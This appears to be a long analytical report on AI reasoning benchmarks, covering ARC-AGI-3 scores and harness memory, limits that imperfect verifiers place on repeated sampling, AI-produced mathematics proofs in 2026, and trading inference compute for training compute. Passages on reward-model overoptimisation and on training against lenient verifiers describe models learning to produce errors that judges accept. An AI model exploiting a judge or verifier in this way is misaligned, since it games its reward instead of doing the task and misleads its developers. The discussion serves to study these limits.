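*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a system without neural networks that searches for short programs with the help of hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of CPU time each, at a cost of $0.000035. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's system, the combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, so explicit search was solving some puzzles that the neural network missed. Chollet had long argued for this kind of combination, but by then general-purpose language models were scoring above 90% without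 it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 penalises brute force

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 games. The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether it wins. For each level it is

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 earns 25%, and one that needs 100 earns 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that later levels count for more and that the baseline is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time.

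This is a demanding standard. People can solve every game, but in July OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore can't be compared directly with those on ARC-AGI-1, where 48% means failing about half the puzzles.

The formula counts every move in the game but not the model's reasoning, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing. Once a model has worked out what the actions do, it can try hundreds of sequences in its chain of thought and play only the best one. The score therefore rewards a model that learns a game's rules from a few moves and then uses its understanding of them to search for a good sequence.

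At first, no leading model could do this. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later.

### Why memory changed the score so much

OpenAI found the 7.8% score puzzling, because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the harness, the software around a model that feeds it input, stores its notes or reasoning, and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the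 plans and conclusions behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI ran the model with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

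A model that retains its conclusions can get a better score with less text. Suppose it needs 5,000 tokens to work out how a game operates and 500 to choose a move. Over 100 moves, it writes 550,000 tokens if it has to work out the game again before each move, but 55,000 if it retains what it worked out the first time. It also plays better, because search depends on using the result of one attempt to choose the next, and a model that loses its conclusions keeps repeating experiments.

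The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The comparison is unsound because OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than on the semi-private ones even with the old harness (13.3% against 7.8%).

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's objection. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any paying developer can use, provided the settings and costs are public. He had good reason to exclude the first kind. Researchers working with Duke University had made a harness by hand for Claude Opus 4.6, and the model scored 97.1% with it on a game they knew and 0% on one they did not. A harness like that contains its designers' solution, whereas one that only preserves the model's own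 reasoning adds no knowledge of the game.

### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September with both kinds of harness. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for the semi-private games, with costs here rounded to the nearest $100:

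| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the standard harness, the medium setting cost 84% more than the maximum and scored far lower. More reasoning costs more on most benchmarks, but the total cost of a game is the number of moves multiplied by the cost of each move. If careful thought doubles the cost of a move but cuts the number of moves from 100 to 40, the game costs 20% less. ARC Prize found that Astra finished games in fewer actions at higher effort, so the software ran the model fewer times.

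With the adapter, the reasoning effort setting made almost no difference to the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Keeping a usable record of the game evidently mattered more than thinking longer before each move.

With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra in eight weeks. Much of the press coverage instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. ARC Prize ran both models under like-for-like conditions with the standard harness, so the rise to 62.7% came from the model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed inside the model, so this result cannot show whether more training compute or a better method was responsible. OpenAI's July experiment is clearer on that point, because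 the score nearly tripled with the same model and less computation.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It kept a compact set of rules for each game and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called this vindicating in Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and suspected it would work best where answers can be checked. Astra's approach was also close to what Chollet had asked for in 2024, a system that builds a program for an unfamiliar task. Astra apparently did this in text, without a separate program-search component of the kind he had proposed.

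Other tests gave mixed evidence on whether Astra's very large gain on unfamiliar games extended to other tasks. Astra ranked clearly first on Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). On a broad index of knowledge, programming and reading from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

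### The scores in December 2026

Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the provider adapter. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, according to Faisal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the widest gap of the three models, at 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Which laboratory is ahead depends on whether memory counts as part of the model. The adapter score is a better measure of what a system can do, because products keep their reasoning, while the standard score better measures how well a model can choose for itself what to write down.

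Developers outside the large laboratories found other ways to give models memory. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's 2026 paper prize with a method that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. Strands Agents, a software toolkit for building AI agents, uses a similar log. In the research behind its design, looking up only the relevant parts of the log took between 4.2 and 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, although ARC Prize had scored the same model at 30.2% in July. Some of the summer's apparent shortfall in intelligence was therefore due to a lack of memory.

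Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because weaker models still do very badly. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. The list doesn't include the harness each model used, so different harnesses may explain part of the gap. Even so, the scores suggest that two models can be about equally good at static puzzles but differ greatly in how well they learn by acting.

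The offline contest for ARC-AGI-3 also produced a surprisingly high score. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Chen's entry came second, 1.4 points behind. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built systems under strict compute limits, so they are not small general models. Still, they show that learning an unfamiliar game no longer requires spending $17,000 or more, as ARC Prize did on each of its Astra runs. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

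### Where Chollet stands now

After Astra's results, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine. This was a large change from 2024, when he argued that language models were holding the field back. He has not accepted that scale alone will solve the remaining problems. In a September analysis that he reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called Astra a step change in capability but declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize noted that the games in ARC-AGI-3 are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

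In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas. Nine months later a model had mastered it, but it is hard to tell whether that took new ideas. Retained reasoning and compaction were settings that OpenAI already used in its products, so they look like engineering rather than new ideas. Astra's tendency to write compact rules for a game may have come from a new training method or from more training with an old one.

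ARC Prize now says the frontier is what it calls the invention gap. In its account of the 2026 results, as Faisal describes it, AI can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it formally. ARC Prize cites the year's mathematical proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, and says they draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, will instead test whether a system can create a new idea when known ones are not enough.

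In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Inventing something new is not easy for most people, so unless ARC-AGI-4 requires only very small inventions, a low score on it would no longer show that AI lacks an ability every person has.

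## Which problems longer search solves and which it does not

Unlike ARC puzzles, most questions have no test for a proposed answer, or only an unreliable one. How much extra search can help then depends on how often the checker makes mistakes.

### How a checker's mistakes limit search

Suppose a model gets a problem right with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Out of N attempts, it accepts on average Npt right answers and N(1 − p)f wrong ones. N cancels out, so the share of accepted answers that are right is

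pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 2% chance of being right (p = 0.02), and a verifier accepts every right answer (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). In 1,000 attempts, it accepts about 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so 29% of the accepted answers are right. In a million attempts, it accepts about 20,000 right answers and 49,000 wrong ones, so the share that are right is still 29%.

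Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out how quickly a search reaches this limit. If the program submits one accepted answer at random, the chance that the answer is right is the share above multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. In the example, that comes to 2% after one attempt, 15% after 10 and 29% after 100. Pass@k is 87% after 100 attempts and keeps rising with more, but the chance of submitting a right answer stays at 29%.

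Either a stricter verifier or a better model raises the limit. Cutting f to 0.5% raises it to 80%. Keeping the old verifier but using a model with p = 0.2 raises it to 83%. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer imposes no such limit, and if it rejects some right answers, the search only needs more attempts.

Rejecting correct answers does more harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar studied software fixes by an AI agent, with a language model judging whether each fix was good. When the agent had only one attempt per issue, discarding the fixes the judge rejected cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of those fixes were correct.

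A search over steps can also fail before it reaches an answer, if the verifier discards every partial solution that would have worked. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu et al., 2025) found that this kind of search gradually lost its advantage over plain repeated sampling as the number of samples grew, and eventually did worse. The failure was more severe on hard and unfamiliar problems, where people most want search to help.

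### Tests and judges that accept wrong answers

Unit tests are the usual verifier for programs, but they miss mistakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this problem on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each collection's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether programs were correct. In a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list, one faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

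Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the larger set if they came from a weaker model than from a stronger one. In many cases, the share of a weak model's passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Such a model could not match GPT-4o by trying again, even with unlimited compute.

Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for bugs. If a correct program scores 1 and a faulty one scores −4, submitting an accepted program raises the expected score only when the program is more than 80% likely to be correct. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they treated compute as free. Easy tasks produce a correct program within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where p is low and most accepted programs may be wrong. For some models,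 the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was small.

Iyengar followed this up with 17 models on HumanEval and found that f rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because GPT-4o's mistakes are more often subtle enough to pass the tests, but it makes far fewer of them. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90% (figures chosen for illustration), 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 97% of GPT-4o's. Because the tests' error rate depends on the model, a developer who switches to a better model has to measure it again.

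Language models can also judge answers that no program can test. Iyengar analysed eight such judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a judge picked at random accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Asking nine times and taking the majority verdict raised these figures to 95.5% and 53.4%, which was no improvement. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight.

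Majority verdicts did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 samples per question, raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. A combined score built from many judges and scoring models was by far the best selector on MATH-500, but it did worse than a single judge on GPQA. Iyengar recommends measuring a verifier on a small set of questions with known answers before deciding how much compute to use for attempts and how much for checking.

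### Mathematics in 2026

Longer search has succeeded most in mathematics. Lean, a programming language, lets a computer check every step of a proof, so f is practically zero in deciding whether a formal proof is valid. Lean explains only part of this success, because models usually found their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, where they had to judge their own work, and translated them into Lean afterwards.

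In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished research problems. Leading public models confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. An unreleased OpenAI model did better, and the company thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct. But OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without experts.

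By the summer, an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and had formalised every proof in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 per problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the cost per problem, and pointed out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving.

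OpenAI gave a fuller account of its failures in October. It had set an unreleased model to work on about 4,000 problems that had defeated specialists, mostly with one prompt each. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 of the problems, a success rate of about 9%. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems on one ranking. One result lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, from about 2.37 to 2.25. Another proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

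The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If the failed attempts took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of thinking for each success. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company did not publish the compute or the prompt for each problem, so the true figure may be quite different. The article also quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat the claim that one agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until others can repeat it with the released model. His doubt is about how much search the proofs took, and a proof that passes Lean is correct regardless of how the model found it.

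Other results took much more search. A large swarm of agents produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company used millions of dollars' worth of compute in its attempts on the prize problems.

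In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones on most random inputs. Its system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The three-hour figure was therefore an average for one kind of attempt, and some problems were solved only by searches many times longer.

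Much of that search happened inside the chain of thought. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that nobody had tailored it to search through proof strategies.

The error record suggests that models also became far better at checking themselves. About 45% of the October papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and they came from a group without Lean proofs. Mowshowitz argues that if the model were poor at checking, mathematicians would have found many more mistakes, since many were eager to find them. He adds that much of the model's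 reasoning went into verification. OpenAI may have filtered out doubtful proofs before publishing, but three known failures among 722 is still a much better record than two successes out of ten in February.

Lean does not check whether the theorem is the one that people wanted. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the paper that came with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

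The gap was larger for Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. The checker correctly accepted the proof as valid, but the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem establishes existence only in a weak sense, which the official statement of the problem specifically rules out.

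### Where more reasoning helps less

Some failures come mainly from perception rather than checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96–98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. This is probably because a model turns an image into numbers before it writes anything. If that step loses a detail, such as whether two lines touch, generating more text can't recover it. The model has to process the image again, for instance by using a tool to enlarge part of it.

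Longer search also can't supply missing facts. A model that never learned an obscure engineer's year of birth can reason its way to a plausible decade, but it can't work out the exact year. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy on factual questions. Some models made more false statements because, after reasoning longer, they attempted questions they would otherwise have declined. Looking the fact up is the obvious remedy and takes far less compute.

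On certain tasks, longer reasoning makes answers worse. Gema and colleagues (2025) built several such tasks for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the model is told that a person has an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and must say how many fruits the person has. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more the irrelevant percentage distracted them. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions better, but tended to apply a memorised solution when a question resembled a famous problem. In another task, models predicted students' grades. With more reasoning, some relied less on hours of study, the most useful clue, and more on weaker ones. Giving the models a few worked examples largely fixed this. The researchers designed these tasks to cause trouble for the models of 2025, so the results show that the effect exists but not how common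 it is in ordinary use.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made the best-known claim about the limits of reasoning. It tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help much.

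Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test was partly unfair. The largest Hanoi puzzles need more text than the models could write, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a short program that prints the Hanoi moves, instead of the moves themselves, models succeeded with fifteen disks.

The objection about length explains the failures at fifteen disks, where a solution at 10 tokens per move would take about 330,000 tokens, but not those at ten disks, where about 10,000 would be enough. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a Spanish team repeated the experiments and partly agreed with each side. The models they tested solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the impossible ones were removed, but still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

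A small error rate could produce that result. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it completes 1,023 moves without a mistake only about 36% of the time. This is LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, and it applies here because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. Writing a program avoids the problem because a computer carries out the moves exactly. Apple's result is therefore good evidence that models of that time were unreliable at long mechanical procedures, but poor evidence that they could not reason.

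The two teams also disagreed about why models gave up early. Apple's researchers treated it as a failure, while the Spanish team thought the models had learned to stop when they were stuck, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. Stopping can be useful because a model that reliably stops instead of inventing a solution submits fewer wrong answers, which has the same effect as lowering f. In July 2025, for example, an OpenAI model responded "no answer" to the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

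### Work without a reliable checker

Writing, business strategy and the choice of a research problem have no automatic checker like Lean, so developers use language models as judges. One method is to train with rubric-based rewards, where somebody writes a list of criteria for each task and gives each one points. A judge model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the points earned divided by the total available. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

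*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) found that training a model with a judge model's rubric scores produced better medical answers than training it with one overall mark from a judge. However, the benchmark also used a model to apply rubrics, so some of the gain may come from learning what scores well with such judges.

The formula for accepted answers also applies to training. *FUSE* (2026) notes that developers now use repeated sampling with imperfect verifiers to train models as well as to answer questions. With p = 0.02, t = 1 and f = 0.05, 71% of the answers that earn a reward are wrong, and training makes these more likely along with the correct ones. The model may then produce more of the mistakes that the verifier misses, so f can rise during training.

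Optimists reply that checking is usually easier than solving. Multiplying 97 by 103 to get 9,991 is easy, but finding those factors from 9,991 takes some searching. Many readers can recognise a good opening paragraph they could not have written. If this holds widely, a model can still improve using feedback from a judge no more capable than itself.

Written proofs offer some support. DeepSeek had left them out of R1's training, but ten months later *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reported training a model to grade proofs and using its grades as rewards. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. But mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is valid, so their grades were good training examples for the grading model. People agree much less about essays, and a business strategy may take years to test.

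The case against learned judges rests on what happens when a model optimises hard against them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large scoring model to stand in for human opinion and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then drew n answers and kept the one that a smaller model liked best. The true quality of that answer, as the large model scored it, closely followed

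R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

where α and β depend on the scoring model, and d measures how far the selection has moved from an ordinary answer. Quality rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration, it peaks at 1.0 with about 150 samples and drops to 0.75 with 22,000. The judge's own score rises all the way, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice the decline. Larger scoring models put off the peak.

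This differs from the limit that Stroebl and colleagues described. Their verifier only accepts or rejects, so extra attempts at a given problem stop helping. When a program picks the highest-scoring answer, extra attempts can do harm, because they turn up answers that score far higher than they should. *P(Yes)* (2026) describes the same danger in a system that fills in forms and puzzles and scores each attempt by a model's confidence that it is correct. The system sometimes chose a worse answer because it had a higher score.

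The best measurements of model judges, such as Iyengar's, use questions with known answers, because nobody can count a judge's mistakes without knowing the right answers. So f is hardest to measure in the kinds of work where developers depend most on judges. There is little reason to expect accurate judgements of strategy from a judge that accepts half of all wrong answers in competition mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

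The proofs in the mathematics papers are overwhelmingly correct, but according to the Hindustan Times article on OpenAI's approach, laboratories have flooded the field with papers that people find almost impossible to follow. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to improve the exposition and citations in future releases. A reward based on Lean can favor valid arguments but not clear ones. However, OpenAI may simply have put little effort into the writing, so the papers do not show how well its model could explain a proof.

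Research taste is even harder to judge. In the October release, the model worked on problems that OpenAI gave it. Mowshowitz, drawing on the economist Joshua Gans, writes that nobody can yet show AI is better than mathematicians at proposing conjectures, though he expects that to change soon.

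## How much inference compute is worth in training compute

A developer can raise a model's scores by using more compute to train it or more compute to answer each question. How much training compute a unit of inference compute is worth determines whether search can replace larger training runs, as McLaughlin hoped in 2024, or mainly adds to their gains.

### From Hex to language models

An early measurement came from Hex, a board game in which each player places pieces to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method and saved copies of them at many points in training. Jones then varied how many positions these copies searched before each move, from 1 to 512. With ten times as much training compute, a player needed only about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same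 strength.

Suppose a player needs 450 units of compute per move to reach a certain strength. If each tenfold increase in training compute cuts that requirement by a factor of 15, the player needs 30 units after ten times as much training and 2 after a hundred times as much. Further training can remove hardly any more search, because the player has to run its network at least once per move.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less compute during play than in training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. The absolute amounts of compute are also very different. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives the rule of thumb that running a model once takes about the square root of the number of operations used to train it. By that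 rule, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations needs about 10¹³ for one run, so multiplying the inference compute by 15 adds very little compared with the training compute until the model has run a great many times.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the Hex experiments and found that the rate at which search can replace training depends on how good the player already is, and that no trade is possible at perfect play. For weak players, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 took about 40 times as much search. Near perfect play, 13 times as much search could cut it by a factor of 40, because larger networks alone could not reach perfect play.

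For most language tasks, they estimated that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Repeated sampling could save much more when answers were easy to check. For formal proofs, a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. Without an easy check, repeated sampling could cut training compute only by a factor of about 10, and this would take 28 times as much inference compute.

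### A small model with search against a larger one

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small language model that used search or revised its answers with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. It tested both on mathematics questions and gave each the same total compute for training and inference combined.

A fair comparison depends on how much people will use the model. Pretraining takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and inference takes about 2N per token. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and trains on the same data, the small model can match its total by multiplying its own inference compute by

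M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will write in its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the small model can use about 258 times its usual inference compute. With R = 22 it can use only about 16 times as much, because the cost of answering now dominates and the saving on training is spread over many more answers.

The small model with extra inference usually did better on easy and medium questions or when R was low, while the larger model usually did better on the hardest questions or when R was high. Extra inference brought only small gains on problems beyond the small model's ability, so no single exchange rate between inference and training compute holds across difficulty levels. The models in the experiment had not been trained with RL to produce long chains of thought, as later models were, so the results probably understate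 what a small reasoning model can do with more tokens.

### Estimates from 2026

Snell and colleagues took the small model as given. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how a developer should train a model that it plans to sample many times. They started from the 2022 Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute but doesn't account for the compute needed to run it. A smaller model trained on more tokens may be slightly worse per attempt, but it can make more attempts with the same inference compute.

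Researchers fitted formulas to 106 models that predict performance from model size, training tokens and number of attempts. The formulas favoured much smaller models with far more training data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. In one test, they gave each model the same training compute and the same inference budget, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while the best Chinchilla-style model, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. By the compute formulas above, the small model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts, compared with about 21 tokens per parameter and two attempts for the larger one.

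All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on some tasks even the best ones solved less than 2% of the problems. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes there is a way to pick out the right answer. The result is good evidence that plans for inference should affect training, but it can't establish how much training compute a given amount of inference compute is worth for the leading models.

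*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses published results for recent models to estimate how much extra inference compute makes up for a reduction in training compute. Its aim is to find out whether extra inference could undermine a legal limit on training compute. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, models needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. The paper reports that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

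The figures also count tokens instead of operations. A model trained with ten times the compute is usually larger, so each of its tokens takes more operations. If the larger model had about three times as many parameters in use, as the Chinchilla rule implies, the smaller model would need only four or five times as many operations. The comparison also mixes models from different developers and dates, so better methods may account for part of the gap.

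| Source | Setting | Saving in training compute | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 10× | about 15× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks | about 10× | 10–100× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Many samples, cheap checking | up to 1,000× | up to 1,000,000× |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Recent models on GPQA Diamond | 10× | about 14× in tokens |

A cleaner comparison in the same analysis uses two open models that OpenAI released together. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every inference budget. It gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on a test of customer-service tasks. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to gain more per token on the harder benchmarks, which agrees with Snell's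 results.

Inference compute can be traded for training compute only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that in every group, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, though that number was generally higher for later releases.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in controlled tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave up to 12 leading models between 10 and 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, summarised long records, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Scores on FrontierMath and several other benchmarks kept rising well past the usual budgets. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably.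 In some tests, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, which a user often cannot provide. The developers have not published the models' training compute, so the study does not show how much training compute the extra inference is worth. It does suggest that better models benefit more from extra inference, in which case the two kinds of compute complement each other as well as substituting for each other.

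### Logarithmic returns and the break-even point

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), observes that a hundredfold increase in inference compute often takes a reasoning model from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark. That is 30 percentage points per tenfold increase, so each extra point requires about 8% more compute. Because these increases compound, the step from 79% to 80% takes about 93 times as much extra compute as the step from 20% to 21%. The score cannot keep rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, since it cannot exceed 100%, and Forethought's charts show such lines as the middle of an S-shaped curve.

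Training compute has diminishing returns too, but the developer pays for it once. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, and each answer takes 10¹⁵. Training ten times longer would add 9 × 10²⁶ operations once. Letting the existing model use 10¹⁶ operations per answer would add 9 × 10¹⁵ each time. If both bring the same improvement, the extra costs are equal after

(9 × 10²⁶) / (9 × 10¹⁵) = 10¹¹ answers

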